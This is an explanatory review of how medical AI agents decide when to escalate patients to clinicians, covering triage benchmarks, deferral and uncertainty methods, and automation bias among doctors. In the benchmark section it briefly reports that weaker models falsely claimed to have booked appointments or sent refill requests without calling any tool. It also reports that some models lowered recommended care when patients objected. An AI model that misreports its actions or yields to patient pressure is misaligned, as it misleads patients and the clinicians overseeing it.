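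The patient's manner had a large effect. Agents did worst on triage with skeptical, stoic and terse patients, who volunteer little information and resist advice. Some of the weakest agents recommended the right level of care but lowered it when the patient objected. The stronger models were also inconsistent. They might screen one patient thoroughly and act too soon with the next.

Safety failures were rarer among the four leading models. In most of their few outright failures, the agent recognised a mental health emergency but didn't give a crisis line number. The weakest models sometimes claimed to have booked an appointment or sent a refill request without calling any tool. Falsely claiming to have escalated a case would be worse than openly refusing to, because the patient would believe that a doctor was going to review her case.

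A model could fail on triage by asking too few questions even if it sent the patient to the right place, so Opus 4.8's 88% pass rate doesn't mean that it missed 12% of escalations. The scores also don't distinguish agents that escalate too little from those that escalate too much.

Another difficulty is that the two judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also came first and second overall. The researchers hid the models' names from them, but a judge may still give higher scores to answers in its own style. As a check, eight clinicians scored a sample of 75 conversations. Their average triage score was within one point of the judges' in 84% of cases, while pairs of clinicians came that close to each other in only 70%. One point is a wide margin, though, when a score of 3 is a pass and 2 is a fail. On average the judges scored lower than the clinicians, by about half a point on triage and almost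 a full point on safety, so clinicians might have passed more of the agents.

Vatanparvar and colleagues then wrote clinical screening and safety principles into the agent's instructions, without changing the model. Pass rates rose to nearly 99% on all six dimensions. The researchers had used the benchmark's own scores and explanations to find out what to fix, so the result needs to be confirmed on cases from another source. It suggests that much of the triage gap comes from what developers tell the agent to do before it acts, and less from the model's abilities.

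### ChatGPT Health's triage advice

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. The best-known test of its judgement is Ramaswamy and colleagues' *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), in which the chatbot told imaginary patients how urgently to seek care. The test gave the chatbot no way to alert a clinician or pass on a case, so it measured the quality of advice rather than an agent's actions.

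The researchers used 30 medical scenarios, each written once with test results and examination findings and once without. They varied the patient's race and gender, whether the message included a remark meant to anchor the chatbot's judgement, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care. This gave 960 messages. For each, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four lettered options: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians had classified every case independently and then agreed on the answer, with reference to clinical guidelines.

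The headline result was that the chatbot recommended too little urgency in 33 of 64 responses (52%) to clear emergencies, but those responses covered only two scenarios. For an asthma attack that an inhaler had only partly relieved, it recommended too little urgency in 28 of 32 responses, often giving the reason that the patient could still speak in full sentences. For diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic, it did so in 5 of 32. It never did so in a further 128 responses to strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta.

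Girish Nadkarni, one of the study's researchers, told OPB that the chatbot got textbook emergencies right but had trouble when there was an "element of time" (*ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, 2026). Similarly, the agents in PatientAgentBench did well on obvious emergencies and worse on cases whose urgency they had to work out.

ChatGPT Health also made the opposite mistake. When patients could safely stay at home, it recommended seeing a doctor in 65% of responses, and in 95% when the message contained no test results. It sent none of these patients to an emergency department, according to Healthcare Brew (2026). Its errors on both urgent and minor cases were towards the middle of the scale. An agent that escalated on such judgements would send clinicians many minor complaints and miss some urgent cases.

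Ramaswamy and colleagues also recorded when the chatbot displayed its crisis message for people at risk of suicide. In one scenario, a patient has suicidal thoughts and has identified a method. The message appeared in all 16 versions without laboratory results and in none of the 16 with them, although the results were irrelevant to the suicide risk. Vatanparvar and colleagues recommend that the software provide crisis information automatically. This example shows that such a feature needs its own tests.

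### How much depends on the answer format

OpenAI objected to the study's design. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the study "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". The company also told Medical Economics that people use the chatbot over several turns and can answer follow-up questions. The study's instructions did prevent such questions by telling the chatbot to choose a letter even if it would normally ask something first.

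Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested this objection by giving the same 60 written cases to six other models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They rewrote each case in a patient's own style, keeping the facts the same, and asked for either a letter or an ordinary written answer. Two language models converted the written answers into letters. The table shows how often responses to the asthma and ketoacidosis cases counted as under-triage.

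| Wording of the case | Answer as a letter | Answer in free text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17% | 35% |
| Patient's style | 21% | 50% |

Every under-triaged free-text answer to the patient-style cases received the letter for "within 24 to 48 hours". But the advice in these answers was typically to be seen the same day and to go to an emergency department if, say, the patient's blood sugar was high or she couldn't check it, and a single letter can't represent a conditional plan like that. Across all the cases, 60% of written answers included advice that depended on something the patient had to check or report, and 37% included a question for the patient.

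The format could also have the opposite effect, so neither format is reliably stricter. In an earlier experiment with their own asthma case, the same researchers found that GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the emergency department in 0% to 24% of runs when they had to answer with a letter, and in every run when they could write freely.

The critique weakens the 52% figure considerably, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because its experiments didn't include that product. Each format also produced a new response, so the experiments can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in its scoring. The symptom-only asthma case remained a problem in every format, with at most 4 of 12 responses recommending emergency care on the main test. The physician who reviewed a sample of answers thought the reference answer for asthma was too strict, so clinicians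 may disagree about whether these were mistakes.

A conditional plan also means something different for an agent, which could look up the latest blood sugar reading, ask for a new one and alert a clinician if no answer came within an hour. A test of escalation should measure whether the agent would do those things, which a single reply can't show.

*HealthBench* (Arora et al., 2025) has the same limitation on a larger scale. It contains 5,000 health conversations, with criteria written by physicians for grading a model's reply. These include whether the model refers emergencies and seeks missing context, which correspond roughly to escalating and asking. But the conversation ends with the graded reply, and the model has no tools, so a high score would show that the model gives good advice, not that it can complete a handoff.

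### Does more reasoning help?

Many recent models produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer, but this may not help them notice when they should stop. According to Zheng and colleagues, *AbstentionBench: Reasoning LLMs Fail on Unanswerable Questions* (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025) found that models abstain poorly on general questions that have no answer. These are not medical cases, and they test abstention rather than escalation, but an agent that can't tell that a question is unanswerable will probably also miss some cases it should hand over.

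Fraile Navarro and colleagues found tentative evidence that extended reasoning may also lead to unnecessary escalation. They instructed models to reason like a frontline clinician and to separate how serious a condition is from how soon it needs attention. With this instruction, Claude Opus 4.6 chose an acceptable level of urgency in 87% of cases without extended reasoning and 82% with it. Most of the difference came from recommending too much urgency when the case described only symptoms. The researchers ran this comparison once and present the result as a hypothesis. Longer reasoning may therefore cause agents to miss some necessary escalations and make some unnecessary ones, so a developer has to count both.

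### Comparing the tests

The tests differ enough that their percentages can't be put on one scale.

| Test | What the model does | Who set the right answer | Unnecessary escalation | Most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Chooses one of four actions | One author | Loses 1 point, against 5 for a miss | Qwen3.5-9B |
| Vatanparvar and colleagues | Talks to a simulated patient and uses tools | Language models applying criteria that clinicians reviewed | No separate figure in the pass rates | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 |
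| Ramaswamy and colleagues | Advises on urgency with a letter | Three physicians | Counted as over-triage | ChatGPT Health, on a small GPT-5 model |
| Fraile Navarro and colleagues | Advises on urgency with a letter or free text | The same three physicians | Counted as over-triage | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 |

The physicians' answers are the strongest reference, but the tests that use them assess advice. PatientAgentBench comes closest to testing a working agent and includes the most capable models. Only Zheng and colleagues report missed and unnecessary escalations separately when handing over is one of the options.

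Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, do better in some of these tests. In PatientAgentBench, the four leading models passed on triage at least 76% of the time and the three weakest at most 46%. Size alone doesn't explain this, since Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse than the smaller Gemini 3 Flash. On the original ChatGPT Health questions, the six newer models that Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested did only slightly better than ChatGPT Health, with acceptable answers 82% of the time compared with 80% on the same 60 cases.

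Zheng and colleagues' audit did not include a frontier model, and none of the four tests includes Claude Opus 5.5, which leads HealthAgentBench. A frontier agent may well miss far fewer than the 32% of escalations that Qwen3.5-9B missed. To show this, researchers would have to give the agent working tools and clinician-labelled cases, then count both the patients it wrongly failed to hand over and those it handed over unnecessarily.

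## Methods for choosing which cases to escalate

A language model's stated confidence is a poor guide to when it is wrong, so developers need another way to choose which cases to send to a clinician. The earliest methods come from medical imaging, where a program called a classifier gives each image a numerical score and sorts it into a category such as cancer or no cancer.

### Choosing between a classifier and a clinician

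CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), which Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues published in 2023, learns from past cases when to rely on a classifier and when to rely on a clinician. It needs the classifier's score, the clinician's opinion and the confirmed diagnosis for each case, and compares how accurate the classifier and the clinicians were at different scores. As Wundram and Baumgartner describe it, CoDoC tunes a range of scores within which it defers to a clinician. If the range is 0.2 to 0.6, for example, the classifier labels patients who score below 0.2 as healthy and those who score above 0.6 as having the disease, and a clinician decides the rest.

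CoDoC doesn't use the image, so a hospital can add it to a commercial classifier without knowing how the classifier works. On archived data from breast cancer screening in the UK, it produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual system of two readers and an arbitrator, with the same rate of missed cancers and 66% less work for clinicians. For tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15%, but only with three of five commercial classifiers. The tests used opinions that clinicians had already given, and clinicians might decide differently if they saw only the cases CoDoC sent them.

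A similar system for liver scans, described in *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74% to 92%. Dividing cases helps most when radiologists and the model have different strengths, and here the radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis while the model was better at diagnosing early scarring.

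### Learned deferral compared with uncertainty thresholds

CoDoC works with a classifier that has already been trained. In learned deferral, developers instead train a model to output "defer" as an extra answer alongside the diagnoses. With an uncertainty threshold, software estimates how uncertain the model is about each image and defers any image whose uncertainty is above a limit, so the model isn't trained to defer.

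Wundram and Baumgartner compared two versions of learned deferral with five ways of estimating uncertainty. They used 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye, about 3% of which showed glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. For each method, they increased the share of deferred images and measured accuracy on the rest, giving healthy and diseased eyes equal weight. If a method defers the right images, accuracy on the others should rise.

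Both learned models deferred the right images at first, but one got worse after deferring about 15% and the other after about 40%. One of them had learned to defer mostly images with glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. A clinic might want a doctor to see those patients, but the model became less accurate on the images it kept.

Three of the uncertainty methods worked as intended, including the simplest, which uses only the classifier's ordinary score. The most promising, SWAG, runs an image through ten slightly different versions of the trained network and measures how much their scores vary. Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network on each run, became less accurate as it deferred more cases. The uncertainty methods were also overconfident, and one would have required a clinic to set the threshold to four or five decimal places.

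The researchers then blurred the test images or added noise to simulate data unlike the training set. The learned models became less reliable, and on noisy images one of them consistently deferred cases it would have classified correctly. SWAG again did best. But when they tried real photographs from a different camera, no model classified them well enough to compare deferral methods meaningfully. The results favour uncertainty thresholds, though the study covers only one disease and two kinds of learned deferral.

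### Agreement between answers

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same model can give different answers to the same case. A developer can run the case several times, or through several models, and escalate it if the answers conflict.

SCOUT (Scalable Clinical Oversight via Uncertainty Triangulation) compares answers from different models, compares repeated answers from one model, and looks for faults in the model's reasoning. If these checks suggest little uncertainty, the software accepts the diagnosis without review. Otherwise, a doctor receives the case with the model's reasoning and the results of the checks.

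A randomised trial at Fuwai Hospital in Beijing tested SCOUT on identifying types of coronary heart disease. According to the registry entry reproduced by Syfrah (2026), seven cardiologists, some still in training, were to review every case in a set of 54 and only the uncertain cases in a set of 56, with the AI's predictions visible in both. A talk at the European Society of Cardiology's August congress, *Clinicians need to review only half of LLM outputs* (2026), reported the trial's main result, that reviewing half the outputs was enough to preserve diagnostic accuracy.

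This is better evidence than a test without doctors, but the trial is small. Even if the AI was right in all 28 cases (half of 56), its true error rate on such cases could be as high as about 10%. Some of the time saved also follows from the design, because doctors spend no time on cases the software accepts.

Other evidence also suggests that disagreement identifies difficult cases. In *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), clinicians checked conclusions that three models had drawn from patients' records. They agreed with the models in all 46 cases where the models were unanimous, but in only 18 of the 24 where the models were split two to one. The clinicians also disagreed with each other more on the split cases. A retrospective study of lung cancer slides, *Automated PD-L1 Tumor Proportion Scoring with Uncertainty-Guided Triage* (2026), likewise found more disagreement among pathologists on slides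 where the model was uncertain. Escalation may therefore send clinicians the cases on which they are least reliable.

Agreement between models is much less useful when they make the same mistakes. *Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* (2026) found that a single language model and a more elaborate system misclassified almost the same set of patients. The correlation between their errors was 0.87, where 1 would mean identical errors. The researchers expected models from different companies to share mistakes too, but did not test this. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) cites an evaluation in which panels of models agreed with physicians no more closely than the best single model did.

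A hospital can also use agreement to check a commercial product. Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* describes a system that checked the output of two imaging models, one of them commercial, on more than 2,900 CT scans. The system missed a wrong output in 4% of cases. If that means 4% of all scans, it could have missed a large share of the errors. If the main model was wrong on 10% of scans, for example, the system would have missed four errors in ten.

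### Assessing the evidence instead of the answer

Running a whole consultation five times takes five times the computation, which can be too much for an agent on a hospital's own computers. Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, tested a cheaper method that needs only one consultation. It works as follows:

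1. The agent takes a history, orders tests and reaches a diagnosis.
2. Software hides the diagnosis and the reasoning, leaving only the history, examination findings and test results.
3. The same model rates whether this evidence is sufficient for a diagnosis, on a five-level scale from 0 to 1. It doesn't write an answer. The software reads the probability that the model assigns to each level.
4. The software corrects for any levels the model favours regardless of the evidence, then calculates the average level, weighted by probability.

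For example, if the corrected probabilities are 10% for level 0.5, 30% for level 0.75 and 60% for level 1, the score is (0.1 × 0.5) + (0.3 × 0.75) + (0.6 × 1) = 0.875. Hiding the reasoning prevents a plausible explanation from making weak evidence look stronger.

The researchers had the agent keep the half of the cases with the highest scores and defer the rest. The table compares this with keeping the half on which five runs agreed most. In these tests the agent was Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model.

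| Cases | Accuracy on all cases | Accuracy on kept cases, evidence score | Accuracy on kept cases, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 551 with common acute conditions | 84.0% | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| 599 with acute abdominal pain | 81.5% | 96.7% | 99.0% |
| 274 from many specialties | 48.2% | 55.5% | 63.1% (225 cases) |

On the acute cases, the evidence score did as well as five runs with about a fifth of the computation. Choosing cases by the probability of the words in the diagnosis gave only 89.8%. The model's stated numerical confidence was hard to use because more than 60% of cases received either 1.0 or 0.95, and no threshold could separate the cases within those groups.

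The score missed an error in one of the abdominal cases. The patient had gallstones and an inflamed gallbladder, but some of the ultrasound signs were absent. The agent got the diagnosis wrong on its first run and right on the next four. The case had a high score because the evidence was sufficient, so only repeating the consultation revealed the problem. Neither method worked on the cases drawn from many specialties because the model wasn't good enough at diagnosing them. With larger models, accuracy on the half of cases the agent kept rose to 81% and 86%, still below the researchers' 95% target.

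Before deploying the agent, a hospital would need to know which of these situations applies. Qiu and colleagues therefore test the threshold on local cases with known diagnoses. The agent may use the evidence score only if the lower confidence limit for its accuracy on the kept cases is at least 95%. With 300 local cases, the agent keeps 150, and the score passes only if at most three of those are wrong. If the score fails, the hospital tries agreement between five runs, and if that fails too, clinicians review every case. Across 200 random divisions of the acute cases, the evidence score passed 98% of the time. On abdominal pain it passed only 17.5% of the time, but agreement between five runs usually passed instead. On the many-specialty cases, no method met even a 90% target.

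The same small model acted as the doctor, rated the evidence and judged whether the diagnosis was right. A larger model agreed with its judgements in 99.5% of the acute cases, so this probably didn't distort the main result. The score also doesn't measure stakes, which is a more important limitation. For example, a patient with appendicitis needs a surgeon even when the agent has ample evidence for the diagnosis.

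### Passing cases through tiers of agents

*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) includes risk in the decision to escalate. The system gives language-model agents roles such as nurse, physician and specialist, and assigns them to three tiers. Each agent reports a risk level, its confidence, its reasoning and whether the case should go higher. The case moves up if one agent or the tier as a whole recommends it, although the next tier can send it back. Another agent then combines all the opinions into a final assessment.

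Most of these transfers are between agents, so they aren't escalations to a human. The system also selects its agents at the start, and a case can't move up if there is no agent in the next tier.

Kim and colleagues report that the system beat other single-agent and multi-agent methods on four of five safety benchmarks. On the triage benchmark it scored 62.0%, compared with 57.1% for the next best method. That benchmark tests whether a model allocates scarce care according to a given ethical principle, not whether it recognises a patient who needs a doctor. The paper is inconsistent about another benchmark, describing lower scores as safer but counting the highest as the best.

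Removing the lowest tier reduced safety the most. Putting the strongest models in that tier worked almost as well as using them everywhere, while putting the weakest there worked less well. A developer who uses a weak model for the first check to save money may therefore lose much of the benefit, because later tiers can't correct mistakes in cases that never reach them.

The system can also request human review. It often did so when its agents were highly confident, usually that the case was high-risk. A rule that escalated only on low confidence would have missed these cases.

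When clinicians gave feedback, accuracy on triage scenarios rose from 40% to 60%. The feedback corrected some of the system's initial errors without making correct assessments wrong. This shows that clinicians could improve the system's decisions, but not that the system had escalated the right cases.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. An agent could continue when the set contains one diagnosis and escalate when it contains several or none. Wundram and Baumgartner mention a related method, by Fang and colleagues, that builds such sets for the deferral decision itself.

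Suppose a clinic has 19 past patients with confirmed diagnoses and wants the set of possible diagnoses for a new patient to contain the correct one 90% of the time. It ranks the probabilities that the model gave to the past patients' correct diagnoses from highest to lowest. It uses the 18th as the threshold, because a new patient would make 20 and 18 is 90% of 20. If the 18th is 20%, the set for a new patient includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 20%.

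| Patient | Appendicitis | Stomach infection | Kidney stone | Diagnoses in the set | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 10% | 5% | Appendicitis | Continue |
| B | 50% | 35% | 15% | Appendicitis, stomach infection | Escalate |

The guarantee assumes that the new patient comes from the same population as the other 19. The probability the model gives her correct diagnosis is then equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 20th among the 20 patients, so it has at least a 90% chance of ranking in the top 18, even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated.

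This coverage guarantee is an average over all patients, so the error rate can be higher among the cases the agent keeps. Among 1,000 patients, up to about 100 sets can be expected to omit the correct diagnosis. If the agent keeps the 500 cases whose sets contain a single diagnosis, and all 100 errors are among them, it is wrong in 20% of the cases it keeps.

The guarantee also fails if the population changes. Suppose the sets contain the correct diagnosis for 95% of younger patients but only 45% of older ones, whose symptoms are less typical. If one patient in ten is older, coverage is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. If the clinic starts serving a retirement home, so that half its patients are older, coverage falls to 70%, although neither the model nor the threshold has changed.

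Qiu and colleagues found a similar problem with their evidence score in liver cancer records. In a group of 181 patients, the model was right in 98.9% of the cases it kept, all of which involved the more common type of cancer. Accuracy on kept cases fell to 88.3% in a larger group with more of a rarer type. It fell to 84.6% when the researchers removed scan results from the original group's records, and repeating the diagnosis five times often reproduced the same errors. Testing on local cases detected these problems, and the protocol sent every case to clinicians in at least 98.5% of trials. But such testing can't detect later changes. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* recommends that people also review a random sample of unflagged cases without knowing the AI's verdict.

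A stricter risk target requires more review. *SCOUT* (2026), a pathology system, flags slides on which it may have failed to find the tissue correctly. With a 10% risk target, it flagged 31% of slides and left unflagged failures in 11 of 113 groups. Flagging the same share at random left them in an average of 16 groups. With a 5% target, *SCOUT* left unflagged failures in three groups but required review of 69% of the groups.

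### Fixed triggers and flowcharts

A fixed trigger sends a case to a human whenever it contains a particular feature, such as chest pain or suicidal thoughts, however confident the model is. So it can catch mistakes the model is confident about, and it doesn't depend on how common a disease is locally. But it also sends clinicians many harmless cases. Like the keyword controller that Zheng and colleagues tested, it can miss a danger that isn't listed or is described in unexpected words.

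A system from the University of California San Diego uses language models to interpret patients' words, but fixed medical rules to decide what should happen next. The rules come from 100 flowcharts developed by the American Medical Association. One agent chooses a flowchart based on the patient's problem, age and sex. Another interprets each reply and follows the matching branch, and a third puts the clinical questions into everyday language. At the end, the system recommends self-care, an appointment or emergency treatment.

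Becker's Hospital Review reported in April 2026 that the system chose the correct flowchart about 84% of the time and followed the steps with more than 99% accuracy, across more than 30,000 simulated conversations. An earlier version of the study, *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025), reported 95.29% accuracy in choosing the flowchart, but it counted any case where the correct flowchart was among the top three as a success.

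Most of the risk is therefore in choosing the flowchart. If the 99% applies to each question and errors are independent, the system would choose and follow the right five-question flowchart without error in about 80% of conversations. Perfect accuracy on the questions would raise this only to 84%. A patient having a heart attack might complain only of an aching arm, and a flowchart for muscle injuries may never ask about her chest. A safer design would check for emergencies before choosing a flowchart and keep checking during the conversation.

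The simulated conversations tested whether the system followed its rules, not whether real patients got the right care. Clinicians can review the conversations and intervene, but the system only gives advice.

Developers can combine fixed rules with measures of uncertainty. The system in *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* (2026) requires a complete symptom history before diagnosing, then checks for disagreement between outputs. *AI-Instigated Human Oversight* (Roy, 2026) proposes four layers of checks, including uncertainty, clinical context and ethics, but leaves testing them to future work.

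### The methods compared

| Method | Signal used | Access to the model required | Main failure | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoDoC | Classifier's score and clinicians' past accuracy | Scores only | Keeps cases with confident but wrong scores | Moderate: archived data from breast and tuberculosis screening |
| Learned deferral | A "defer" answer learned in training | Usually the ability to train it | Learns shortcuts and copes badly with altered images | Limited: two methods on one eye dataset |
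| Uncertainty threshold | Score, or variation between versions of the model | Scores for the simplest method, the network itself for others | Overconfidence makes the threshold hard to set | Limited: the same eye dataset |
| Agreement (SCOUT) | Differences between answers and faults in reasoning | Text output from several models | Models share the same mistake | Moderate: a randomised trial, but with seven doctors and 110 cases |
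| Evidence sufficiency | Model's rating of the evidence, without the diagnosis | Probabilities of possible outputs | Misses errors in interpreting good evidence | Moderate for archived cases, none in live care |
| Tiered Agentic Oversight | Risk, confidence and recommendations from several agents | Text output | The first tier misses the danger | Limited: benchmarks and a study with clinicians |
| Conformal prediction | Number of diagnoses in the set | A score for each diagnosis | The patient population changes | Mathematical proof, but only while its assumptions hold |
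| Fixed triggers and flowcharts | Named symptoms and answers to set questions | None for the rules, text output to interpret replies | Misses unlisted dangers or uses the wrong flowchart | Limited: large tests, but with simulated patients |

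## What happens when the case reaches a clinician

Every method for choosing which cases to escalate relies on the clinician judging them better than the agent would have. But the clinician often starts from the agent's account, and may accept a mistake in it. Researchers have tested this by giving doctors AI advice that contains deliberate errors.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models that included how to evaluate their output. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary reference sources. Half the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers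 put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. The trial's registry entry, reproduced in MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and says that trained doctors should be able to identify them.

Three doctors graded the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. The score covered the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the next steps, with the most points for the final diagnosis.

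| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Score for the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

In the preprint, the 95% confidence interval for the 14-point loss runs from 8.3 to 19.7 points. The averages appear to cover all six cases, including the three with unaltered advice. If the whole loss came from the other three, it averaged about 28 points across them. Using the advice was optional, and according to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

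The trial shows that a course on AI doesn't make doctors immune to automation bias. It can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. It also had no group without AI, so we can't tell whether the flawed set of recommendations was worse than no advice. The sample was small and came from one country, and the doctors worked from written cases with no patient to question.

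The review *Augmentation or erosion* (2026) describes a 2023 mammography experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues found a larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. They believed a new AI product was suggesting categories, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

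| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong.

In both experiments, the advice was wrong far more often than a hospital would accept from a product in general use (30% of the later mammograms and half of the altered group's cases). Such rates may be realistic for escalated cases, because an agent that escalates when it is uncertain sends doctors the cases it is most likely to get wrong. But an escalation also warns the doctor that there may be a problem, and the participants in these experiments had no such warning.

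*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* suggests that a warning helps. In this later trial, 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Everyone's advice contained errors, so the trial doesn't show how much of the harm from those errors the warnings prevented. The warnings would presumably fail when the rating models make the same mistake as ChatGPT-5.1.

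There is less evidence of doctors copying AI assessments in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which a chatbot prepared some of them for a specialist's consultation. Software trained to distinguish the specialists' notes on these patients from their notes on others did little better than chance. This counts against wholesale copying, but occasionally accepting a wrong suggestion might not change a specialist's notes enough for the software to detect it.

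### Guardrailed AMIE

Google has tested a complete handoff from an AI system to a doctor. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) adapted AMIE, Google's diagnostic chatbot, to question patients without giving them individual medical advice, such as a likely diagnosis or next steps. A supervising doctor reads the case later and makes those decisions. The adapted system, called guardrailed AMIE or g-AMIE, sends every case to a doctor, so the study tests the quality of the handoff rather than the decision to escalate.

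One agent takes a general history, asks questions to narrow down a provisional list of diagnoses, then summarises the conversation so that the patient can correct it. A second agent checks each reply for medical advice before the patient sees it, and can revise it up to three times. A third writes a note for the doctor and a draft message to the patient. The note follows the SOAP format that doctors already use: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (measurements and findings), assessment and plan.

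The doctor sees the note beside the full transcript, edits the note and the message, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

Patient actors played each of 60 scenarios three times by text chat, once with g-AMIE, once with a primary care physician early in independent practice, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians worked under the same ban on advice as g-AMIE and wrote the same documents. Experienced physicians then reviewed each case without knowing who had taken the history, and a separate panel of physicians rated the results.

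| Result | g-AMIE | Primary care physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations without individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Warning-sign questions covered | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| Correct diagnosis listed first (scored by a language model) | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Message sent, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

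Physicians spent about 40% less time reviewing a g-AMIE case than physicians in an earlier AMIE study spent on a full text consultation. Reviewing g-AMIE's cases took slightly longer than reviewing the clinicians' cases, probably because g-AMIE wrote longer notes. The 40% figure compares two separate studies, and neither measured ordinary face-to-face appointments.

The results don't show that g-AMIE is better than clinicians at their normal work. Nobody had trained the clinicians to take a history while withholding their conclusions, and physicians in particular learn to draw conclusions as they take the history. Vedadi and colleagues, who work for Google, acknowledge that the study probably underestimates clinicians.

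The supervising physicians thought that about 40% of note sections and messages, across all three groups, needed clinically significant edits. But when the independent panel compared g-AMIE's diagnoses before and after editing, it judged that the edits had improved them in 6.7% of scenarios and made them worse in 21.7%. Edits to the human clinicians' cases improved the diagnoses in 17% to 20% of scenarios. Part of the difference between g-AMIE and the clinicians may be statistical, because diagnoses that are already good have more room to get worse than to improve.

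Diagnostic scores also don't measure everything the supervisors contributed. They corrected invented or misremembered details and improved the recommendations for follow-up. They often added that a patient needed a higher level of care. In one case, g-AMIE's note left out the possibility that the patient would have to go into hospital, an omission that could matter more than the order of the diagnoses.

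### When adding a clinician lowers accuracy

If review can make an AI's diagnoses worse, perhaps an accurate agent shouldn't hand over its cases. The best-known evidence for this is a trial in which the AI did better alone than doctors did with its help. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave doctors an hour to work on up to six written cases. Half the doctors could use a language model as well as their usual resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the trial had 50 doctors, and their median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

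Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors made the general argument in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that they cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Adding AI improved results when humans were better than the AI, but adding a human made results worse when the AI was better. They attribute the worse results partly to algorithm aversion, people's tendency to override a program even after learning that it is more accurate. So doctors can lower accuracy by rejecting good advice as well as by accepting bad advice. Two co-authors have a financial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs the healthcare company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

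However, reviewing an escalated case differs from diagnosing every case jointly with an AI. The doctors in Goh and colleagues' trial had to decide what to ask the model, while the researchers wrote the prompts for the model-only test. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested a more structured system on the same cases. The doctor and the AI each gave an opinion, and the system then set out where they agreed and disagreed. Doctors scored 75% with conventional resources, 85% if they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% if they gave their own first. The AI alone scored 87%, which wasn't significantly different from either result with AI. So how the doctor and the AI work together seems to affect whether adding a doctor lowers the score.

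An agent that is more accurate than doctors on average can be less accurate on the cases it escalates. Suppose it is right in 90% of all cases but only 40% of the hardest tenth, where doctors are right 60% of the time. Sending that tenth to doctors raises overall accuracy from 90% to 92%, even if doctors would do worse than the agent across all cases. The meta-analysis is therefore a stronger argument against having doctors review every case than against selective escalation.

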